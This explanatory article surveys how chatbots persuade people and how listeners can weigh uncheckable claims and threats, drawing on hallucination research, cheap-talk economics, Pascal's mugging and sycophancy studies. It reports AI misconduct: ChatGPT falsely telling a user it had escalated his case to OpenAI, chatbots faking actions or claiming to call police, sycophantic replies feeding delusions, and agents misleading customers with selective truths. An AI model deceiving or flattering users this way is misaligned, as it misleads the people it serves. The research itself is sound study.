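# Chatbot persuasion, unprovable claims and unverified threats

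## What an unprovable claim is, and how belief in one is measured

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. Widely used ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models, statistical systems that developers train on enormous collections of text to write fluently. Conversations with chatbots can persuade people, meaning change what they believe or do, through either true or false statements. Users cannot check some of what a chatbot asserts, such as that it is conscious or that it has seen secret files. Researchers in several fields have studied whether people believe such claims and how people judge reports of danger from sources they cannot verify, including reports that AI itself is the danger.

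Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, received one such claim from ChatGPT just after he realised that it had been encouraging him in a delusion. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", and that staff would see the case as a high-severity incident. None of this was true, as Nolan reported in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025), but Brooks could not check because he had no view into OpenAI's systems. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later read the transcript and began to doubt what he knew. He had to ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT could now report conversations, and the company confirmed that it could not.

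### Why some claims escape checking

An unverifiable claim is a statement, true or false, that the listener cannot check with the time and means available. This definition depends on the listener as well as the statement, so it helps to distinguish three situations that people easily confuse.

Some chatbot claims are false, and anyone can find that out. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A reader who saw all three would know that at least two were wrong without looking anything up. Three popular chatbots also gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and a reader could find that all three were wrong by checking a library catalogue.

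Other claims can be checked in principle, but not by the listener at the time. The report to Brooks is an example, because the facts that could settle it were inside OpenAI. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes more ordinary cases from real conversations, in which a chatbot presented invented output as the result of running code, claimed to have opened a link, or confirmed that it had set a reminder. Some users caught the fabrication and others did not challenge it. A user can discover that a reminder was never set when it fails to arrive, but that may be too late. There can also be too many claims to check during a conversation. In one set of experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaders made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the typical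 conversation lasted 14 minutes. Software could check those claims afterwards by searching the web, but hardly anyone could have done so while chatting.

A third group of claims has no accepted test, and consciousness is the standard example. OpenAI could read every log it holds and still not know whether ChatGPT feels anything. An experimenter who invents a secret file can count how many participants come to believe a falsehood, but one who studies claims of consciousness can count believers without knowing whether they are right. An unproved claim may still justify action when enough is at stake.

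### What the claims are about

Many uncheckable claims concern who or what the chatbot is, what it feels, what it has access to and what it can do. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) sorted 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use, with separate categories for two kinds of these claims. One category covers claims about access, actions or commitments that are implausible for the chatbot. The other covers claims or hints that the chatbot has emotions, consciousness or sentience, and includes 21.2 per cent of the chatbot messages. Because all 19 people reported harm, that figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

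The two sorts of claim differ in whether anyone can check them. A phone call could establish whether "I have alerted the police" is true, but there is no similar way to check "I believe in you, with every ounce of my soul", which one of the chatbots wrote.

Claims about hidden facts concern other people and institutions: what a company is concealing, who is watching, what colleagues privately think. Moore and colleagues found messages in which the chatbot assured users that others admired them, and one in which it predicted that the user would soon be interviewed, "Monitored (a little)" and heavily recruited. The difficulty in checking such claims is often practical, since the people concerned may be out of reach or have reasons to deny them.

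Some claims are about future danger. A warning reports a danger that the speaker does not claim to control, as when ChatGPT led Brooks to believe that the technological infrastructure on which the world depends was about to fail. A threat is a statement that the speaker will cause harm, usually unless the listener complies. "The power grid will fail on Friday" is a warning, while "I will shut down the grid on Friday unless you send the password" is a threat. A listener needs to know how the speaker could have found out about the danger in a warning, and whether the speaker could carry out a threat and would do so if refused.

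Chatbots' statements about AI can blur the line between a warning and a threat. "AI systems will take control" is a warning if the chatbot presents itself as an observer. "We will take control" is closer to a threat because it includes the chatbot among those causing the harm. Even so, the same program may produce either sentence without any power to bring the event about.

Sources disagree about whether to call any of this lying. Nolan's article calls the false report to Brooks a lie. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an account of 16 models at work in a long-running experiment called the AI Village, avoids the word for similar self-serving falsehoods because the models' intent is unknown. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested honesty by looking at statements that a model "believes" to be false, which requires some way of establishing what it believes. The scoring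 rule in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instead compares each claim by a customer-service agent with the company's actual policy. It does not count omission or steering as false claims, so an agent could use carefully chosen truths to talk a customer out of a refund without being scored as making a false claim.

Deception, in the sense that covers all these cases, means causing a false belief through statements, omissions or a hidden motive. Applied to a chatbot, the word describes the effect on the user and the instructions someone gave the system, without assuming that the chatbot intends anything. Because deception requires a false belief, nobody can show that a chatbot deceives a user by claiming to be conscious without first showing that it isn't. Moore and colleagues count such claims, but they label them as misrepresenting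 sentience, which assumes that the claims are false.

### How a model comes to state what it has not observed

A language model builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how probable it is after the text so far. It doesn't need to have observed what it describes, so it can write about a secret meeting, with a date and a room number, by producing text that resembles people's descriptions of meetings. Kalai and colleagues show why models produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text is true. They prove that a model's error rate in writing valid statements is at least roughly double its error rate in telling valid statements from invalid ones. A model can tell them apart well when the facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, but birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a fifth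 of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. People who rate answers during training also often prefer confident ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. But those signals may not reach the reader, who sees equally fluent prose whether or not the model is uncertain.

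A chatbot's statements about its own powers come from the same process, and *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) shows that they may depend little on what the chatbot can actually do. Lee gave eight models the role of assistant at a water park, without stating what the assistant could do, and presented an incident of unwanted touching that ended in injury. In one version the victim told the story alone, and in the other the people involved argued in front of the assistant. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5 and an older Mistral model never claimed to take real-world action in the first version, across 100 sessions each. In the second version they did so in 98 to 100 sessions, with statements such as "I'll notify the police", although their ability to notify anyone had not changed. GPT-5.6 made no such claim in either version, so the behaviour is not inevitable. Some of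 the replies may have been role-play, but a frightened guest would have no way of knowing that.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets demanding conditions for saying that a model can inspect itself and report what it finds. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes, through a route inside the model rather than through rereading its own earlier words. The model must also represent the state as its own before putting it into words. A chatbot that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training.

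Conversation alone cannot show whether a model is introspecting or making things up, so Lindsey altered the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added that pattern while the model was processing something else, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time when the injection had a suitable strength and position. This shows that a model's description of itself can sometimes reflect its internal state. Lindsey could not verify the other details the models added to their correct answers, and leaves open the question of subjective experience.

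Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also describes a comparison in which models' judgements about grammar tracked their own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did. So far, models seem to report feelings less reliably than concepts. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers put models into an artificial "pain" state that changed their behaviour and that the models could learn to name. When asked about it, the models gave almost no reports beyond those in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

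*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reads the wider literature more favourably, as proof that models have some measurable access to their own states, and asks whether training distorts what they report. Training could distort denials of feelings as much as claims to have them. If developers train a chatbot to deny being conscious, its denial is weak evidence about whether it is.

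### How studies measure a change in belief

Most persuasion experiments measure belief with a numerical rating. In three of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. Each time, the researchers averaged the answers to three questions to reduce noise in the score. The same procedure works for a factual claim if participants rate how likely it is to be true. A higher second rating shows only that participants believe the claim more, and is not evidence that the claim is true.

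Software randomly assigned each participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation. People who choose to discuss government secrets with a chatbot probably differ from people who don't, and random assignment keeps that difference from being mistaken for the chatbot's influence. The control group also talked to a chatbot, but about a neutral subject. This active control accounts for any change that comes from chatting to a machine and answering the same question twice.

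Suppose a treated group's average belief rises from 40 to 52, while a control group's rises from 40 to 42. The treated group rose 12 points, but it would probably have risen 2 points without the treatment, so the effect is 10 points. Researchers call this effect a percentage-point shift. Because real groups seldom start with exactly the same average, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model that adjusts the final ratings for the initial ones.

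A rating taken minutes after a conversation may reflect politeness, or an argument that the participant will soon forget, so researchers use follow-up surveys. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again after 5 to 10 months and compared early and late ratings for the same conversations, so that a change in who answered would not be mistaken for a change in belief. The effects had shrunk considerably. Dropout during the experiment can also distort the results, especially if one group loses more people. Between 3.5 and 5 per cent of participants dropped out of these experiments, unevenly across groups in two of them, and the researchers checked that their main comparisons held under unfavourable assumptions about the missing answers.

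Behaviour provides a further test of belief because acting on a belief can mean giving something up. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, so one percentage point corresponded to a penny per person. The stake is small, and giving a penny to charity is quite different from quitting a job over a chatbot's warning. But measuring donations guards against treating every change in a rating as a change in conduct, and earlier work had found that effects on attitudes and actions can be unrelated.

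The average doesn't show how the change was distributed. In the invented example, every treated person might have become mildly interested, moving from 40 to 52. Or four in five might have stayed at 40 while the fifth became a convert and went to 100, which gives the same average. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also counted people who changed sides. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

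Even that count can miss a large change in belief among very few people, which is what matters most when the claim is that someone is in danger. If one person in a thousand went from 40 to 100 and everyone else stayed the same, the average would rise by 0.06 points, far less than the margin of error of about 1.5 points either way in these experiments' main comparisons.

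## When it is reasonable to believe or act on a claim that cannot be checked

Bayes' rule is the usual standard for judging whether a change in belief is justified. It is a theorem of probability that shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. The prior is the probability of the claim before the evidence arrives, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

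Suppose an office worker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her employer is secretly reading her private messages, and a chatbot then tells her that it is. Her prior odds are 1 to 999. If the chatbot is ten times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, her odds become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 per cent, so the claim is still almost certainly false. If the chatbot would make the claim just as often either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her belief should not change, however confident the chatbot sounds.

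Nobody has measured this ratio for most of what chatbots say, so a listener has to estimate it by considering how the chatbot could know. If a chatbot has no access to the employer's systems, its answer cannot depend on what they contain, so the ratio is close to 1. Asking again adds little, because the second answer comes from the same source. Even a researcher could not estimate the ratio for claims of consciousness, because there are no settled cases of conscious and unconscious systems to compare.

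### Details that prove nothing

A false story can contain true details. Suppose the chatbot names the company's head of security, and the worker looks up the name and finds that it is right. The name is non-diagnostic, meaning that it barely supports the story even if the match feels like confirmation. It is on the company's website, so a chatbot could supply it just as easily in a false story. If the name would be right in 99 per cent of true stories and 95 per cent of false ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.04, and finding that the name is right raises her belief from 0.99 per cent to 1.03 per cent.

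Extra details also make a story less probable at the outset, since all of them must be true for the whole story to be true. A detail gives the worker strong evidence only if it is hard to get right without the access the chatbot claims to have. An example would be the wording of a message she sent yesterday from her own phone and never showed to the chatbot.

### Acting on a claim that is probably false

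The worker doesn't have to believe the claim to act on it. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the danger is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If a separate phone costs £50 and would prevent a loss of £10,000, the threshold is 0.5 per cent. She puts the probability at about 1 per cent, so she should buy the phone even though she is about 99 per cent sure that nobody is reading her messages. If 100 people in her position did the same, they would spend £5,000 in total and one of them would avoid losing £10,000.

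This calculation assumes the precaution always works. If the phone would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold doubles to 1 per cent and her belief falls just short of it. The calculation must also include any harm the precaution does, which can be far more serious than losing £50 if a chatbot's warning leads someone to leave a job or stop taking medicine.

A dishonest sender can exploit the rule because he supplies some of the numbers. Suppose the worker thinks a stranger's story has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. A £50 precaution would then be worth taking if the loss were more than £5 million, and the stranger can simply say that it is £6 million. He can also keep each request small and return often. A person who pays £50 every week, each time for a reason that passes the test, pays £2,600 a year. Many precautions take little money or effort, which is one possible reason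 for negatively biased credulity, the tendency to believe statements about hazards more readily than statements about benefits.

People who hear a warning they cannot check can protect themselves by choosing their own precaution instead of the one the speaker proposes. Someone who phones to say that criminals are emptying your bank account, and asks you to move the money to a "safe" one, gains if you comply. Calling the bank on the number printed on your card takes a few minutes, protects you if the attack is real, and gives the caller nothing.

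### What a message can convey when it costs nothing

A sender who would gain from a precaution may still be telling the truth. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such a message can convey when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different outcome.

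The simplest version of their model can describe a warning. A danger has a severity between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses a level of precaution and wants it to match the severity, so a danger of 0.4 calls for a precaution of 0.4. The sender wants a slightly higher level, say 0.5, perhaps because he sells locks, and this gap of 0.1 is his bias. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the precaution taken and the one they wanted.

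The sender cannot credibly report the exact severity. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would report a danger of 0.4 as 0.5. A receiver who expected that would subtract 0.1, and the sender would then exaggerate further. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender can convey only which of several ranges the severity falls in. With a bias of 0.1 there are at most two messages, "low" for severities below 0.3 and "high" for those above. The receiver responds with the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees a severity of exactly 0.3 wants a precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so he is indifferent between the messages. Below 0.3 he says "low", because "high" would produce more precaution than even he wants.

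In this two-message case, the dividing point is 1/2 minus twice the bias. The sender raises the alarm more often as the bias grows, from 70 per cent of the time at a bias of 0.1 to 90 per cent at 0.2. At 1/4 the "low" range disappears, and at that bias or above no message can carry information. Smaller biases allow more precise messages, with three ranges possible at 0.05. Even then, communication can fail, because the sender has no reason to send informative messages to a receiver who ignores them all. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof of the theorem.

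The model describes nearly the best case for a chatbot's warning. In it, the sender knows how severe the danger is, whereas a chatbot may have no information about the danger, in which case its warning conveys nothing even if the chatbot is unbiased. The receiver in the model also knows the sender's bias, but few users know what a chatbot's developer rewarded in training.

### Proof, cost and tests

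Some senders can prove what they say. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory, begun by Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981), in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. For example, suppose sellers each hold a certificate of quality with a score from 0 to 100. If buyers assume that a seller who shows no certificate has the average score of 50, every seller above 50 will show theirs. The silent sellers now average 25, so those above 25 have a reason to show theirs too. This continues until only the worst sellers stay silent and buyers read silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

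The same reasoning applies to a man who says he has a document proving that a factory is about to explode but won't show it. If people with such documents show them 90 per cent of the time, a refusal occurs in 10 per cent of true cases and in all false ones. The refusal therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, and a listener who had given the story a 1 per cent chance of being true should lower that to about 0.1 per cent.

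That inference fails when an honest sender could not prove the claim either. If senders could show a document for only one true claim in twenty, silence would occur in 95.5 per cent of true cases, and its ratio would be 0.955, which is almost no evidence. For consciousness the ratio is 1, because a conscious chatbot would have no more proof to offer than an unconscious one. The lack of proof is therefore no evidence either way, and the listener is left with the prior. Dishonest senders can exploit this by saying that the proof is classified or locked away. The listener then has to judge how likely that excuse is to be true, and liars can use it as easily as honest people can.

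A sender without proof can still provide evidence by doing something that would harm them too much if the claim were false. An engineer who resigns and publishes a warning under her own name loses her salary, and risks her reputation if she turns out to be wrong. This is informative only if people with false warnings are less willing to do the same, and some people who are sincerely mistaken will do it. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work in which a sender who can visibly destroy some of his own money can convey more than with words alone. A chatbot that writes "I could be deleted for telling you this" has only described a possible loss, and it can produce that sentence as easily as any other.

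Listeners can often do better by setting a test themselves, because a sender who chooses the evidence will choose something that fits the story. If a chatbot claims that it can read the files on a user's computer, the user can save a random four-digit number in a new file and ask for it. A chatbot without access would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing correctly. If a chatbot with access would always answer correctly, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and raises a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 91 per cent. A wrong answer would rule the claim out, provided the user decides beforehand what counts as failure and doesn't accept excuses afterwards. Passing would establish access to the files but wouldn't make the chatbot's account of what its developer is hiding any more credible.

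### When a threat is credible

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, so a threat is convincing only if that person has some reason to go through with it. A commitment that is hard to undo, such as a public promise that would be humiliating to break, can create such a reason. The threatener must also be able to do the harm. At the start of Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger threatens to shoot the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who points out that the mugger has no gun. A chatbot that can only send text to one user is in much the same position when it threatens to shut down a power grid, though the same threat would deserve more attention from a program with access to the grid's controls.

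Compliance with a threat must also reduce the danger enough to justify the payment. Suppose someone demands £50 and threatens a loss of £10,000. The loss has a 1 per cent chance of happening if the victim refuses and a 0.8 per cent chance if he pays. Paying reduces the chance by only 0.2 percentage points, which is worth £20, so the victim should refuse. He should still be willing to spend £50 on a precaution that would prevent the loss altogether, because that is worthwhile whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.5 per cent.

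### Pascal's mugging

These calculations break down if there is no limit to the stakes someone can claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The carets denote repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

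Yudkowsky asked what would happen if an AI assigned probabilities by a formal version of Occam's razor, under which a hypothesis is more probable if a shorter computer program can describe it. The stranger's story is complicated, so its probability is tiny, but describing 3^^^^3 takes only a few symbols. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. If the AI multiplied the stakes by the probability, the remote chance that the stranger was telling the truth would outweigh every other consideration in its decisions.

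Bostrom's dialogue makes the same point with a promise. After his threat fails, the mugger offers to bring Pascal ten times the value of his wallet the next day if he hands it over. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of keeping a promise, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal replies that he is far less likely to deliver that much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days against the loss of one, and because Pascal values each extra day equally and without limit, he hands over the wallet.

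Pascal would have kept his wallet if there were a low enough upper limit to how much any outcome could matter to him. With a limit of a million happy days, a one in 10 quadrillion chance of even the best outcome is worth almost nothing. With a limit above 10 quadrillion happy days, he would still hand over the wallet. Near any limit, though, a billion more deaths would make almost no difference, which is unattractive to anyone who cares how many people a disaster kills.

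Another reply is that a promise or threat should seem less probable as it gets bigger. Pascal reasons this way about money. If a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. This discount is reasonable because a liar can name a large number as easily as a small one, while few honest people could deliver the larger amount. On this view, Pascal's mistake was to give promises of every size the same probability. But the discount is hard to turn into a general rule. Yudkowsky considered treating hypotheses as less likely if they require huge amounts of computation, and called this "a hack". The same rule would favour the idea that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, which would take less computation than real galaxies. A rule strict enough to defeat a threat against 3^^^^3 people would also make a real danger of that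 size impossible to believe in, whatever the evidence.

Readers who commented on Yudkowsky's post questioned whether paying would help. The stranger might kill the people after taking the money, or spare them without it, and one reader suggested that these possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third objected that people's record is weak evidence about a being from outside the universe, and that a stranger without such powers is already lying to get money. Yudkowsky's post had already explained why this does not settle the matter. Unless the possibilities cancel exactly, even a minute difference between them is enormous when multiplied by 3^^^^3 lives.

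One commenter refused to pay as a matter of policy. If he gave in to such threats, anyone could control him by inventing a large enough number, and others would learn that it worked. But for someone who counts 3^^^^3 lives in full, the cost of paying a great many muggers is still trivial by comparison. The argument for refusing is stronger if people make threats because threats work, since a habit of paying would then also increase the tiny chance that someone with real powers makes one. It is weaker for warnings, because refusing to pay can discourage an extortionist but a listener's policy has no effect on an asteroid's path. Ignoring all uncheckable warnings would discourage fraudsters, but it would also mean missing the warnings that are true.

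Yudkowsky also asked whether he was just ignoring very small probabilities. Doing so would defeat the mugger's argument, but ten thousand risks of one in a million add up to a risk of about 1 per cent, and a person who ignored each of them would ignore the total. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or try to prevent them. A warning of catastrophe with a 1 per cent chance of being true is therefore an ordinary problem of precaution, however high the stakes. It isn't always easy to tell an ordinary risk from a Pascalian one, because the stakes can be vast even when a claim involves no magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks for a pint, citing plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

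### How a rational listener can become certain of a falsehood

A listener who is wrong about how a message was produced can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still become certain of something false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how this could happen with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with users. In the paper, "delusional spiraling" means a belief in something false that grows over a long conversation.

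The model concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulations the user begins undecided, at 50 per cent. In each round she randomly picks an answer to state as her opinion, and if she is 70 per cent confident in an answer, she picks it 70 per cent of the time. The bot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply accurately reports one of the two, picked at random. A sycophantic reply contains whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the bot has to make it up. The proportion of sycophantic replies is the model's main setting. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins. The bot has no aim beyond agreeing with her in each round.

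Chandra and colleagues first model the user as a perfect reasoner who naively believes that the bot is always impartial. She therefore treats every reply as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60 per cent divided by 40 per cent). A fully sycophantic reply reflects only her own opinion, so its real ratio is 1. If twelve more replies support the false answer than the true one, she becomes 99 per cent sure of the false answer.

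Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted those in which the user reached 99 per cent confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It was significantly more common when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when every reply was. In that case no real evidence reaches the user, and what she ends up believing depends on the opinion she happens to voice first. To separate the effect of agreement from that of falsehood alone, they also simulated a bot that made up random claims regardless of the user's opinion. That bot also misled some users, but fewer at every level, because its errors did not follow their beliefs and reinforce them.

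Restricting the sycophantic bot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the model, when a user voices the false answer, an impartial bot gives her a fact that supports it 40 per cent of the time. A sycophantic bot can do so if either of its two facts supports that answer, which happens 64 per cent of the time. A user who has come to favour the false answer therefore hears true facts for it more often than against it.

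The researchers then had the user suspect that the bot might be sycophantic. She knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but she has to estimate how often it does so while also estimating the answer to her question. Her suspicion helped a great deal. When most replies were sycophantic, she usually noticed, and her confidence stayed near 50 per cent. She was most vulnerable to bots that were sycophantic some of the time, and the risk was significantly higher than with an impartial bot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. For this informed user, a sycophantic bot that told only the truth was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. Suspicion may help real users less. Allan Brooks came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but went on believing it.

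Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to a judge in a theory called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor could choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who knew this would correctly estimate that each incriminated defendant had a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and would convict all 60.

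Knowing the strategy limits how often a listener can go badly wrong. If the informed user is right about how bots behave and how common each degree of sycophancy is, then by the laws of probability she will reach 99 per cent confidence in the false answer in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all those bots. The naive user has no such protection. The "ideal Bayesians" of the title therefore include one who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about the chatbot, and that assumption produces most of the effect. A small risk can still harm many people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

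The simulations cannot show how often real people spiral. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, though they report that the general pattern does not depend much on them. Their simulated user also hears only from the bot. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, adds how much the user likes flattery and how genuine the sources are. In that model, sycophantic feedback strengthens an initial leaning once it passes a critical threshold, and the user's opinion can switch between two stable interpretations, one of them delusional.

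In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) combine an experiment with an analysis of a user who states a hypothesis to a chatbot and receives examples chosen to fit it. They prove that the average belief in each hypothesis across many such users does not change, because the examples only reflect what users already believed. But each user grows more confident in the hypothesis she happened to state.

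In a test of this, 557 people tried to guess a rule governing sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people assume that the numbers must go up by two. Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence in it and received another set. Some got sets chosen to fit their guess, such as 8-10-12, and others got random sets of even numbers. A third group used GPT-5.1 without instructions about which sets to give. Only 5.9 per cent of that group found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale. The results for people who got only confirming sets were similar, at 8.4 per cent and 9.5 points. With random sets, 29.5 per cent found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points, which was reasonable because most of them were still wrong. More people in the random group left without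 giving a final rating, so the size of that fall is uncertain. Another group got sets chosen to contradict each guess, and 14.1 per cent of them found the rule, fewer than with random sets.

A puzzle about even numbers involves no fear or earlier convictions, and three rounds are far fewer than the hundred in the simulations. Two other projects study how belief changes during a conversation. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) presents a statistical model for real chat logs that separates the chatbot's influence on the user from the user's influence on the chatbot, and from the tendency of each to repeat itself. It estimates how strong each influence is and how quickly it fades. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), people rated their belief again after every message from a chatbot arguing against their view.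 About half barely changed their minds during the four-turn conversations. The rest changed their minds substantially in the early turns and then moved partway back, whereas the naive user in the simulations tends to grow steadily more certain.

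## Experiments on how far chatbots change opinions, and why

Only experiments can measure how much a chatbot changes real people's opinions, though simulations can show how it might do so. In experiments with tens of thousands of participants, mostly on political questions, a conversation of about 6 to 14 minutes typically moved opinion by 4 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the shift in political opinions faded within months.

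### Chatbots against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments covered ten British policy proposals. Each conversation lasted 2 to 10 turns, and nobody told participants whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, told to argue from facts and evidence. The software blocked copying and pasting, so the human persuaders had to write their own arguments.

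Those humans differed widely in skill and preparation. Some were members of the public, and others had advanced through a four-round online persuasion tournament. Elite debaters, who had competed at world championships, chose their issues, researched them beforehand and practised on real participants for about an hour and a half. They could win bonuses of £1,000. The researchers also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, paid them £140 an hour and gave them the issues a week in advance. The typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

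AI moved opinion further than every group of people did: 8.2 points further than ordinary people, 5.6 further than the tournament's winners, 4.6 further than the elite debaters and 5.9 further than the canvassers. In the first two experiments, AI's effect averaged 13.9 points compared with the control conversations, so the debaters' effect was about two-thirds as large. Skill helped, since the debaters did better than ordinary people, but the researchers found no individual human who was more persuasive than AI.

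In the fourth experiment, which measured donations of up to £1 to Save the Children, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. Claude was told to explain what a donation achieves, because earlier work had found that information-dense conversations change political action less than they change opinions. The result shows that AI can be better than professionals at persuading people to make a small donation, though not necessarily with the method that worked best on opinions.

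### Why information persuades

The most obvious difference between the AI and the debaters was how much they wrote and how fast. An AI message averaged 294 words and was ready in less than a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues held some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. In the same experiment, they gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments. The unrestricted AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. It beat the restricted AI by 4.2 points, so the restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters.

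The restriction cut the average number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

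This evidence is strong but indirect, because the researchers randomly assigned the speed limit, not the claims. A slower conversation also gives people more time to think of objections. The data also don't show why extra claims would help. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument a particular listener cares about. Listeners may also take a long list as a sign that the case is strong, which would make persuasion depend less on the quality of the arguments.

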